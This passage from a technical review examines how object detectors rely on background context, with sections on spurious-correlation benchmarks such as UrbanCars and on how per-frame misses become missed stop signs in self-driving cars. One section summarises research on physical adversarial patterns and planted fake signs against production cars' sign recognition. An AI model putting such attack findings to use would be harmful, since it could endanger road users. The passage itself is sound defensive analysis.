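A detector can miss an object by giving it a box whose score is too low, or by producing no suitable box. To tell these apart, Zlotnikov and colleagues counted a box as suitable if it scored at least 0.01 and its overlap with the object's true box (the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover) was at least half. They then compared scores before and after the background changed, using only objects that had a suitable box both times. The table shows the average changes across the five detectors.

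| Fit between object and new background | Objects with a suitable box | Score where a box remained |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second fifth | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle fifth | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth fifth | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Highest fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Most of the loss came from missing boxes. A plausible explanation is that a detector considers many positions in each image, nearly all of them empty, so it learns to reject a position unless there is enough evidence of an object. The features at each position draw on a wide area, so that evidence includes the scene. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar scene offers few cues to support a candidate box. If a box does form, the object's own appearance may be enough to give it a high score.

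The experiment measured the detectors' output rather than their inner workings, so it does not confirm each step of this explanation. Boxes scoring below 0.01 counted as missing, so the detectors may still have produced some of the missing boxes with very low scores. The comparison of scores also left out every object that lost its box, and those objects may have been the hardest to recognise.

Lowering a detector's confidence threshold can recover a missed object only if the detector produced a box for it. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that lowering the threshold recovered some of the missed objects, but a substantial gap remained even with the threshold near zero. Lowering Autoware's default thresholds would therefore probably not recover most misses of this kind.

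Low confidence is not a reliable warning either. Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, built about 106,000 COCO pictures with misplaced objects and tried to identify those objects from a classifier's low confidence. The method was unreliable because the classifier had seen the same kinds of object in training and could recognise them by their appearance. If a detector produces no box for an object, there is also no confidence score to check.

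### Why very typical scenes also did worse

Detectors did best on scenes in the middle of the compatibility scale, so a more fitting background did not always help. On unaltered photographs, they had 8 to 23 percent more misses in the most compatible fifth than in the middle fifth.

Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about familiar scenes, including the lighting and the size and position of objects. A car pasted into a street might meet some of these expectations and violate others, for instance by being too large for its place on the road. The detector would have no such expectations about a car in a scene that has little to do with cars.

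This explanation works less well for the unaltered photographs, where the objects had their natural size and lighting. Accuracy may have declined there because very typical scenes are more crowded. Books in a library stand in rows and hide one another, and a street often contains many distant cars. Ranking objects by compatibility does not control for crowding or size. When the researchers sorted backgrounds by uncorrected frequency, accuracy rose and then levelled off instead of declining. The evidence that unlikely scenes cause misses is therefore stronger than the evidence that very typical ones do.

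### What pasting could account for

The blending software trims the object's outline, softens its edge, adjusts its brightness by up to 15 percent and blurs it slightly. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the main experiment with five settings, from a raw cut-and-paste to much heavier blending. The number of misses varied with the setting, but the general relationship between compatibility and performance remained. None of the settings corrects the perspective or lighting direction, or adds a shadow.

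The figures for missing boxes allow a rough estimate of the damage from editing. Every object went through the same editing process, but the share with a suitable box fell by only 3.6 percent in the middle fifth, compared with 22.5 percent in the lowest. If editing did equal harm everywhere, it could account for about a sixth of the loss in the least compatible scenes. It may well do more harm there, because a sofa photographed indoors would blend in less well on a sunlit beach than in another living room. That could affect even a detector that had learned nothing about where sofas belong.

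When the researchers replaced everything except the marked objects with a solid colour, misses rose by an average of 13 percent. Blurry random patterns raised them by 32 percent. In the run with all 80 categories, which used the same photographs, natural backgrounds raised misses by an average of 46 percent. That run scored only one object per picture, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a new scene can cause more misses than a background with no scene in it.

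Moving an object within its own photograph had a smaller effect. Detectors missed the moved object 16 percent more often on average, with almost no change for YOLO26M and a 41 percent rise for Faster R-CNN.

### Retraining on altered pictures

Zlotnikov and colleagues next tried to reduce the problem by retraining YOLO26M. They added about 11,000 altered pictures to COCO's 118,000 training images and trained a separate version of the detector for each kind of alteration. On 990 unaltered test photographs, these versions had 8.9 to 21.1 percent fewer misses than one trained only on the original images. Swapping backgrounds reduced misses by 17.7 percent, but shrinking objects gave the largest reduction of the five main strategies. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from more varied training data rather than from weakening the link between objects and scenes.

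Training with background swaps improved results on swapped backgrounds only a little. The version trained this way kept 38.5 percent of the reference accuracy, compared with 34.6 percent for the version trained without altered pictures. Both figures are far below the 93 percent that YOLO26M kept in the main experiment, so the two tests are not directly comparable.

The retraining may also have caused more false alarms. The retrained versions produced 22 to 36 percent more boxes per image, but the fraction of measured objects they found rose by at most about 0.03. Some of the extra boxes may have marked real objects that the test did not count, but others were probably false alarms, which can make a car brake needlessly.

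### Road scenes

In *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) tested how much a detector uses the road to find vehicles. They trained a detector on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, and ran it twice on the same images. In the second run, they set the features from the road area to zero at an early stage of processing. The detector found 76 percent of cars in the first run and 65 percent in the second, which they report as a drop rate of 0.11.

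Detection worsened most for small vehicles, and removing the sky had less effect than removing the road. In one picture from the CARLA driving simulator, another detector found three of four vehicles, but only one after the researchers masked the road.

The measured dependence was much weaker in some other data. For cars in Virtual KITTI, a set of simulated driving scenes, the largest drop rate for any part of the background was 0.03. At the other extreme, removing vegetation gave a drop rate of 0.44 for trains in a set of real driving images, but that set contained only 18 trains.

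Setting the road's features to zero is a harsher change than replacing one road with another, because a detector never encounters such a blank area in training. It may also remove information about the vehicle itself, since each feature summarises a small patch of pixels and features just outside a car can include its edge. The edge makes up a larger share of a small car, which could explain some of the extra loss for small vehicles. The drop of 11 points may therefore overstate how much the detector relied on the road as context.

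An object's position on the road can also affect whether a detector finds it. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a test of Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a written prompt names. The researchers used an image generator to add objects at random places in images of real streets. Misses clustered in particular parts of the image, even when the added object was always a robot, and the researchers concluded that location mattered more than the kind of object. But a new location also changes the object's contrast with the road surface, so the test cannot separate the effect of contrast from that of learned expectations about where objects appear.

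Models can also use cars as context for recognising the road. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, studied segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. They removed one object at a time and used another network to fill the gap. Removing a car substantially changed how well the model labelled the road in 21 percent of cases and the pavement in 22 percent, counting both improvements and losses. In one serious error, after a car was removed, the model labelled a pavement where there was none.

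Retraining on pictures with objects removed lowered the figures to 9 and 14 percent. It helped less with real photographs without cars. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the original model scored 0.86 for roads in pictures with cars and 0.68 in pictures without them. For pavements, the scores were 0.67 and 0.40. Retraining raised the scores for pictures without cars only to 0.72 for roads and 0.46 for pavements. Most of the gap may therefore come from other differences between the two groups of pictures, such as narrow lanes and footpaths that are harder to label.

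### Evidence of weak dependence

Nemes and Jordan (2018) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*. For each of the 80 COCO categories, they painted over every object of that category in grey, ran two detectors on the altered pictures and measured accuracy for the other categories. The detectors were Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, an older relative of YOLO26M.

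Detection of stop signs hardly depended on the objects around them. Faster R-CNN kept 98.9 percent of its average precision for stop signs when people were hidden, and hiding any other category had even less effect. YOLOv2's lowest figure was 98.1 percent, when cars or cows were hidden. Results were similar for bears, trains and giraffes. Detection of a few categories depended heavily on other objects nearby. With people hidden, Faster R-CNN kept only 34.8 percent of its average precision for snowboards and 48.6 percent for toothbrushes. It kept 76.6 percent for knives when dining tables were hidden. Nemes and Jordan concluded that detectors usually do not depend strongly on other categories, except for objects that are hard to identify from their own pixels.

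The researchers also painted over the objects the detectors were meant to find. Accuracy for bears fell to zero or nearly zero. But Faster R-CNN kept 57.5 percent of its average precision for stop signs, and YOLOv2 kept 33.9 percent, although the signs had lost their colour and lettering. A grey octagon on a pole still looks much like a sign, and other objects with distinctive outlines, such as aeroplanes, also remained partly detectable. The surroundings may have helped too, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the outline.

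COCO's categories do not include roads, kerbs, poles or buildings, so these stayed visible when Nemes and Jordan hid the other COCO objects near a stop sign. Their result is good evidence that these detectors did not need nearby people or vehicles to find a stop sign. It does not show that the detectors would do equally well if the junction were hidden too.

*Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors* (2021) provides some evidence that detectors do use an object's surroundings. When the researchers generated images that made a detector report a chosen object, other objects that often accompany it also appeared, in their usual positions. Detectors had evidently learned these arrangements, and the researchers thought detectors probably also use them to recognise objects. That would be compatible with Nemes and Jordan's results if most objects can be recognised without such help.

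### How far the results can be reconciled

The studies disagree partly because they report different measures. Zlotnikov and colleagues emphasise the relative increase in misses, while Nemes and Jordan report the share of average precision that remains. On the second measure, the detectors in the main ContextShift experiment kept 78 to 93 percent of their average precision, compared with 98 percent or more for stop signs with their neighbours hidden. This difference is real, but much smaller than "227 percent more misses" and "almost no effect" suggest.

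The experiments also changed different amounts of the scene. Hiding one category leaves most of the background intact, and that background can still support the detection. Replacing the whole background removes this support and may add evidence against the object. Both results can therefore be correct for the same detector.

The effect seems to depend consistently on the type of object. The largest losses came with snowboards, toothbrushes and small vehicles, which have little distinctive detail for a detector to use. Shetty and colleagues found something similar with image classifiers, including one trained to recognise whether a picture contained a computer mouse. In more than 90 percent of cases, it gave a higher score to a picture with the mouse removed than to one with the mouse left in and another object removed. Hiding neighbouring objects had little effect for stop signs, whose shape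 and colour are standardised. The tiny effect on cropped German signs also fits this pattern.

A large, clear stop sign should therefore be less affected by a change of scene than most objects. Distant or faded signs, and traffic lights that occupy only a few pixels, should be more vulnerable. None of these experiments tests those predictions directly. A suitable test would paste the same signs and lights, at several sizes, into ordinary junctions and other road scenes, and count the misses in each. It would also need detectors trained for driving, because most of the detectors discussed here were trained on COCO, and the street detectors of Son and colleagues were trained on relatively small datasets. These experiments also scored single images rather than the series of frames that a moving car records.

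## UrbanCars and the attempt to train background dependence away

If a model relies on the background because of regularities in its training data, engineers should be able to reduce the problem by changing the data or how the model learns from them. Several such remedies work well when the misleading cue is already known. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested them on pictures with two misleading cues. Many of them reduced the errors from one cue but increased the errors from the other.

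### Two misleading cues

Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting cars onto photographs of streets and country roads. Each picture has a car in the centre and another object on the right. The model has to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan or hatchback, or "country", such as a truck or van. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds include forest and field roads. The urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and the country ones include cows and horses. Stop signs are therefore among the misleading cues in this test, which doesn't measure whether the model can detect them.

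In the training pictures, the background matches the type of car 95 percent of the time. The object also matches the type of car 95 percent of the time, independently of the background. The test set has equal numbers of every combination. The table shows how ResNet-50 did after standard training.

| Background | Object | Share of training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | about 99% |
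| Reversed | Matches | 4.75% | 82.3% |
| Matches | Reversed | 4.75% | 86.4% |
| Reversed | Reversed | 0.25% | 28.4% |

Li and colleagues report these results as drops from 97.6 percent, the average accuracy when each combination is as common as in training. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when the background was reversed, 11.2 when the object was reversed and 69.2 when both were. The last drop left accuracy at 28.4 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, so the network usually chose the car type that the surroundings suggested.

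The drop when both cues are reversed is much larger than the sum of the two separate drops. To see how this can happen, suppose the car itself adds 3 points to the score for the correct type, and the background and object add 4 and 2 points when they match but subtract the same amounts when they don't. The model is right if the total is above zero. With only the background reversed, the total is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. With only the object reversed, it is 5. With both reversed, it is −3, and the model gets the car wrong, a failure that testing one cue at a time would not reveal.

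### Balancing the groups

Standard training gives little weight to the rarest combinations. An engineer can correct this by discarding common examples until every group is the same size, or by giving rare examples more weight. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that these methods did as well as more elaborate ones on the usual benchmarks.

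Discarding pictures to balance the groups removes most of the training data when one group is very small. UrbanCars has eight groups (two types of car with four combinations of cues), and cutting them all to the size of the smallest leaves only 1 percent of the training pictures. When Li and colleagues did this, the drop for both cues shrank from 69.2 to 6.3 points, but average accuracy fell to 71.1 percent.

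Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, keeps all the pictures and concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write its objective as

minimise over θ: max over g of E[loss(θ) in g],

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and g for a group. This is the worst-group loss, L_wg, used as the training target. The table compares three invented models on a common group with 95 percent of the examples and a rare group with 5 percent.

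| Model | Loss, common group | Loss, rare group | Average loss | Loss with equal weights | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 2.00 | **0.148** | 1.025 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.173 | **0.375** | 0.60 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.400 | **0.40** |

Model A scores best under standard training, B under equal weighting and C under group DRO. Of the three, C performs best on the rare group and worst on the common one.

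The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. It then updates the model by an amount proportional to the group's weight. If both weights start at 0.5 and η is 0.1, then after one example from each group with model A's losses, the rare group's weight rises to 0.55 and the other group's falls to 0.45. The rare group keeps gaining weight until its loss comes down.

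Large networks complicate this because they can memorise every training picture. The training loss is then close to zero in all groups, which leaves almost nothing for the objective to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to limit memorisation, for example by stopping early or penalising large weights more heavily than usual. They tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. After tuning, accuracy in the worst group was 63.7 percent with standard training, 88.0 percent with extra weight on rare groups and 91.4 percent with group DRO.

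### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier turns the features that earlier layers compute into a score for each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) that a network can compute good features of the object and still give the background too much weight in this layer. They trained a network on pictures of birds whose backgrounds always matched their type. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on pictures with land and water backgrounds, but about 94 percent on pictures with plain grey backgrounds.

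Their remedy starts with a network trained in the standard way. They discard its last layer, freeze the rest, and train a new last layer on a small set of pictures split equally among the groups. On the standard version of Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 percent and lowered average accuracy from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. Retraining takes minutes because the features need computing only once.

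Retraining the last layer worked less well when Li and colleagues tried it on UrbanCars, where accuracy on cars with both cues reversed was still 45.2 points below the average. The choice of pictures may partly explain this, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that the new layer should learn from pictures the network has not already trained on.

### Altering the pictures

Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training pictures. If an engineer swaps the backgrounds between urban and country cars, the background no longer predicts the label. Li and colleagues found that different alterations can interfere with one another, so they designed Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, plus one for the original pictures. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture most resembles and weights the layers' answers accordingly.

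The table compares the remedies on UrbanCars, with the drops in percentage points.

| Method | What engineers must know about the cues | Average accuracy | Drop, background reversed | Drop, object reversed | Drop, both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nothing | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Discarding to balance | Both cues in every training picture | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
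| Group DRO | Both cues in every training picture | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both cues in the pictures used for retraining | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | Which kinds of cue mislead, and how to alter them | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Li and colleagues used validation pictures with labelled cues to decide when to stop training, so even the standard network depended on some knowledge of the cues. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them. An engineer who doesn't know the cue can't easily tell which model is least affected by it.

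### Suppressing one shortcut and exposing another

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels for only one of the cues. With background labels, group DRO cut the accuracy drop for reversed backgrounds from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the drop for reversed objects grew from 11.3 to 26.9. With object labels, the drop for reversed objects almost disappeared, but the drop for reversed backgrounds grew from 15.4 to 31.4. Balancing and last-layer retraining also increased the drop for the unlabelled cue.

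Methods that infer the cue from a model's mistakes had the same problem. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, gives extra weight to the pictures it got wrong and trains again. After one pass through the data, the first network's answers agreed with the background 82.6 percent of the time and with the object only 60.6 percent of the time, so its mistakes mostly reflected the background. Giving those mistakes extra weight reduced the background drop to 8.1 points and raised the object drop to 13.3. When the first network trained for two passes, the background drop was instead 23.3 points and the object drop 5.3.

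Li and colleagues interpret such results as increased reliance on the remaining cue. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows mathematically that errors can increase even if the model gives that cue no more weight. In the sum above, a car with only its background reversed scores 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the model gets it right only because of the object cue. If training removes that cue, the score falls to −1 and the model gets the car wrong, even though the background still counts for 4 points. A car with both cues reversed improves from −3 to −1, but the model still gets it wrong.

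In Alavi's simplified model, training against more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy in particular groups. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern. Accuracy on cars with both cues reversed rose in every experiment with labels for one cue. Alavi also tested the prediction on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. Training against the background cue raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 percent, while accuracy on birds with only the watermark reversed fell from 97.3 to 93.5 percent. Training against both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2 percent.

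The side effect can be much larger. In an experiment with cats, dogs and eight artificial cues, training against four cues lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Learning to ignore some cues evidently did not teach the network to ignore misleading cues in general. *GRIT* (2025) gives similar evidence from UrbanCars, using 256 pairs of training pictures that differed only in a cue. Worst-group accuracy was 56.7 percent when all the pairs varied the background, 43.8 percent when they all varied the object, and 71.9 percent with a mixture.

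### Small objects away from the centre

The cars in UrbanCars are always in the middle of the picture, but a road sign is often small and off to one side. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested the effect of size and position with a dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and pasted the objects back at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner. The background was either the object's own or one from another picture.

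Changing the background lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on centred objects from 72.4 to 55.9 percent for the largest, which covered a quarter of the picture, and from 45.8 to 11.8 percent for the smallest, which covered a sixteenth. Size mattered more than position. The pasted rectangles included some of the original surroundings and had visible edges, so misleading scenes don't account for all of the loss. The results still support the expectation that distant signs, which appear smaller, are more vulnerable to misleading backgrounds than near ones.

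Remedies that ignored size and position helped little. After Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned the network on a set made up mostly of larger objects on their own backgrounds, it scored 57.6 percent on the hardest combinations. Retraining the last layer raised this only to 59.8 percent, and Just Train Twice lowered it to 46.5. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of every combination worked much better. For the smallest objects in the centre, a random background then lowered the score by about 8 points instead of 34. This method required examples of every combination, which the researchers could produce at will.

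### Large pretrained models

Training on more pictures does not reliably remove these shortcuts. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. When they put a similar watermark on every test picture, ResNet-50's accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. Versions of CLIP, trained on at least hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, lost only about 4 or 5 points. But one network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures depended more on backgrounds than the same design trained only on ImageNet, unless the researchers fine-tuned the whole network.

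UrbanCars remains difficult for such models. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) presents a correction for CLIP that needs no further training. It raised a large CLIP model's accuracy on cars by more than 12 points when the background was reversed, but only to 47.2 percent. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports 81.2 percent accuracy on the worst combination of cues, 42.5 points above a plain linear classifier using CLIP's features. In the same comparison, every method that used a language model to name the misleading attribute did worse than the plain classifier.

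### Where the scores stand

The 2023 scores are no longer the best, but they are hard to compare with newer ones because results for the same method vary greatly between papers. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, averaged their results over ResNet-50 and a transformer, while Alavi used ResNet-50. Both report accuracy in the worst of the eight groups, whereas the figures from Li and colleagues are for cars with both cues reversed.

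| Method | Li and colleagues | Alavi | Wang and Lu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 28.4% | 20.0% | 47.7% |
| Group DRO | 75.2% | 80.5% | 68.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 44.5% | 86.9% | 66.2% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 90.8% | not tested | 72.1% |
| New method | – | 94.1% | 77.3% |

Alavi's method compares a model's mistakes with the pictures it classifies confidently, uses a language model to suggest what differs in the surroundings, and tests each suggestion by editing pictures. It reached 94.1 percent with the benchmark's own tools for swapping backgrounds and objects, but only 72.0 percent with edits from an image generator. The generator was the weak point, since across the datasets only 14 to 43 percent of the accepted edits changed the type of background. Edits can also damage the object. In the bird experiment, training against the background cue gave 93.4 percent in the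 worst group, but only 63.4 percent when 5 percent of the edits had replaced the bird with one of the other class.

Wang and Lu's method corrects the network's internal features at a layer where the cue's influence has begun to spread but can still be undone. The method needs a mask showing where the cue is, even when classifying new pictures. UrbanCars is therefore close to solved for engineers who know the cues and can alter them cleanly, but much less so for anyone working with ordinary street photographs.

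### What a fleet can collect

A company that operates self-driving cars can list some difficult settings in advance. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) proposes comparing the conditions in which a vehicle will operate with those in existing datasets, so that engineers can fill the gaps. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no features of a scene, such as darkness or roadworks, give 1,024 settings, and training needs examples of each with and without a stop sign. Many of these would be extremely rare. If three independent cues are each unusual in 5 percent of pictures, all three are unusual in about one picture in 8,000.

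A fleet can find unusual settings that no one has thought of. Suppose one kind of misplaced sign turns up once every 100,000 miles. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would see one about every eight years, while a fleet that covers a million miles a week would see ten a week. Engineers could add pictures of these signs to the training data, and the experiments with balanced groups suggest that this should help.

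The difficulty is recognising that the car has missed something. Useful clues could include a supervising driver who brakes when the software would not, a mapped sign that the camera failed to find, or a sign that the detector reports only at close range. Alavi also found useful examples without labels, by looking for low confidence and for disagreement between two models, but this method would not reveal a sign that both models missed.

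Engineers also cannot simply keep the pictures that are difficult for a model. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested several difficulty scores on UrbanCars pictures with a misleading object. On a scale where a perfect ranking gets 100 and a random one gets 5, a score based on how often a network learned and then forgot a picture reached 13.8. A score based on how unusual the picture was for its class reached only 5.2. Across ten datasets, selecting difficult examples sometimes weakened the spurious correlation but did not reliably produce a robust model.

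The added pictures also have to include scenes without the target object. If engineers add only pictures of stop signs that the detector missed in car parks, car parks become evidence for stop signs, and the detector may start reporting signs that aren't there. The training set also needs pictures of car parks without stop signs, including some with red advertisements or other lookalikes.

One round of collection is unlikely to be enough, because a model's mistakes tend to reveal its strongest shortcut first. In one of Alavi's runs, the watermark problem became apparent only after training had corrected for the background. Each correction can also cause errors in settings that the previous version handled well. Engineers therefore have to test each new version separately on every setting they have collected, because results for the average, or even the worst group, can improve while those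 for another setting get worse.

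## Commercial sign recognition and the step from a missed frame to a missed sign

The laboratory detectors had one picture of each object, but a car approaching a stop sign records it dozens of times and may also have a memory and a map. A system may therefore rarely miss a sign completely, even if its detector often misses signs in single frames. How rarely depends on whether the missed frames are spread across all signs or concentrated on a few. Accuracy on single cropped pictures, such as the German classifiers' 99 percent or more, doesn't show how the missed frames are distributed.

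### Four production cars on a rooftop

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sign recognition in four cars sold in the United States. The four were among five listed models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to say which four they tested. They counted a sign as recognised if the car showed it to the driver at the right moment. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

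The researchers set up signs on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove past them at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. Some signs carried printed patterns meant to hide them from a detector. The patterns came from three published designs, each in two versions, and were tested in 30 combinations of pattern, car and type of sign. In 28 combinations, the pattern had no effect in any of three runs. In the other two, which both involved the same car and a stop sign, the pattern hid the sign in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6 percent against academic models other than the ones used to make the patterns. The design with the highest reported rate, 89.8 percent, did not hide a sign from any of the cars.

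These altered signs stood on the same roof as the unaltered ones, in similar light, so comparing them tests the effect of the sign's surface and not its background.

The runs with unaltered signs are slightly more relevant to background dependence, because they took place on a car park roof rather than at an ordinary junction. The cars recognised the signs in all 15 runs, six of which used stop signs. But the signs were clean and brightly lit, the cars were moving slowly, and stop signs are not rare in car parks. The result is consistent with the expectation that a system can recognise a clear stop sign with little reliance on its surroundings, but it is a weak test of that expectation.

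### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues investigated why the patterns did so badly by parking each car, showing it a sign for one or three seconds and then removing the sign. They drove past the empty spot 20, 40 or 60 seconds later. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds in every run. These systems stored the sign with its position and cleared it once the car had passed, whereas ordinary tracking typically keeps an undetected object for no more than about three seconds.

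Sign memory makes a real sign harder to hide and a false one easier to plant. Divide the approach into m stretches, each long enough for the system to store a sign, and suppose that an alteration works in each stretch with probability x. Then

chance of hiding a real sign throughout = x^m,

chance of planting a false sign at least once = 1 − (1 − x)^m.

If x is 0.5 and there are five stretches, the chance of hiding the sign is 3 percent and the chance of planting a false one is 97 percent. In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Wang called faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) later supported this, reporting that false signs registered on production cars in 97 percent of runs. The researchers had to clear each car's memory between runs to keep one result from carrying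 over to the next.

Memory can't fully explain why the cars resisted the patterns. The only car without memory resisted all six altered signs it met, and the only car that the patterns fooled had memory. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the academic ones for the patterns to work on them.

The formula for hiding a sign also assumes that the stretches are independent, which the tests give some reason to doubt. One of the two successful patterns came from a design that had fooled other academic models less than 20 percent of the time, yet it hid the sign for the whole approach in all three runs. Within each of the 30 combinations, the three runs had the same outcome. Success seems to have depended much more on the pairing of pattern and detector than on luck in particular frames.

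### From frames to signs

The same arithmetic applies to signs that nobody has altered. Suppose a detector misses a sign in any one frame with probability 0.3, the car gets ten usable frames, and one detection is enough because the system stores it. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all ten frames is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million.

Now suppose that 2 percent of sites have a background that raises the probability of a miss to 0.95 per frame, while the other sites stay at 0.3. The average per frame hardly moves:

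0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.313.

The share of signs missed in all ten frames becomes

0.98 × 0.3^10 + 0.02 × 0.95^10 ≈ 0.012,

or about 12 in a thousand. That is roughly 2,000 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 2 percent of difficult sites. An engineer who measured the average of 0.313 and assumed independence would expect about 9 missed signs in a million.

More frames help much less than they would if all sites were alike.

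| Usable frames | Signs missed per million, all sites at 0.3 | Signs missed per million, 2% of sites at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,430 | 17,900 |
| 10 | 6 | 12,000 |
| 20 | less than 0.001 | 7,200 |

The 2 percent and the 0.95 are invented, and the result also depends on other assumptions. The calculation still treats the frames at a difficult site as independent, which understates the number of missed signs. If the outcome were the same in every frame, extra frames would not help, and the car would miss about 19 signs in a thousand. A system that needed two detections to accept a sign would miss about 18 in a thousand, even with independent frames.

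However, a sign grows in the image as the car approaches, so the sign itself should provide stronger evidence. If the probability of a miss at difficult sites fell to 0.5 for the last three frames, the car would miss fewer than 2 signs in a thousand. Some of those late detections would be of little use, because stopping gently from 30 mph takes about 30 metres. A car that first detects the sign 15 metres away has to brake hard or overrun the line.

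### Why a fixed background defeats repetition

Capturing a sign in many frames helps when the cause of a miss changes from frame to frame, as motion blur and vibration do. It helps less when the cause is the background, which changes very little. As a car drives towards a sign on a blank wall, its camera records the same wall in every frame, slightly larger each time. If the wall lowers the detector's score in one frame, it will probably lower it in the next.

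Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that a detector's errors should be consistent when its inputs are very similar, for instance when the same object appears twice in identical surroundings. In one of their recordings, a lidar detector lost a car for three time steps, probably because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. A tracker that treated misses as independent, each with a probability of 0.05, would have cut its estimated probability that the car existed from 0.999 to 0.11, while one that allowed for persistent misses would have put it at 0.875.

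That correction raised their overall tracking scores by only 0.2 to 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. It also helps only with objects the detector has already found. If the detector never finds a sign, there is no track to continue and nothing to store in memory.

Some misses last only a few frames. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes detectors that lose an object between frames although little has moved, and a tracker can often fill such gaps. Bursts of frames also helped the camera-trap detectors of Beery and colleagues at new locations, although the background stayed the same throughout each burst. But an animal turns and moves, so some frames show it in an easier pose, while a road sign only gets bigger as the car approaches.

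In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) found a case in real driving data where the BEVFusion detector missed a vehicle directly ahead in the recording car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or about 160 frames at ten frames a second. Even with a miss probability of 0.95 per frame, 160 independent misses in a row would happen only about 3 times in 10,000. The object was a vehicle rather than a sign, and Kaul and colleagues do not say what caused the miss, so the case is evidence that misses can persist across frames, but not that they depend on the background.

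The danger from missed frames depends partly on how many occur in a row, which an average miss rate doesn't show. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate, as long as each run of misses was short. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The probability of 14 misses in a row is about 5 in 100 million if each frame is missed with probability 0.3, and about one half if each is missed with probability 0.95. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception system is safe, accordingly lets the relationship between single-frame errors and sequences of errors vary with driving conditions.

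### What a map or a second sensor adds

A map can supply a sign that the camera misses, because the map's errors don't depend on the view through the windscreen. If the camera misses 12 signs in a thousand and the map contains 95 percent of all signs, the system misses only 0.6 in a thousand, provided the gaps in the map are unrelated to the camera's misses. They may well be related, because temporary signs and signs on new roads or in private car parks are in unusual places, which maps also tend to cover badly. If the map contained only half of the signs that the camera misses, the system would miss 6 in a thousand.

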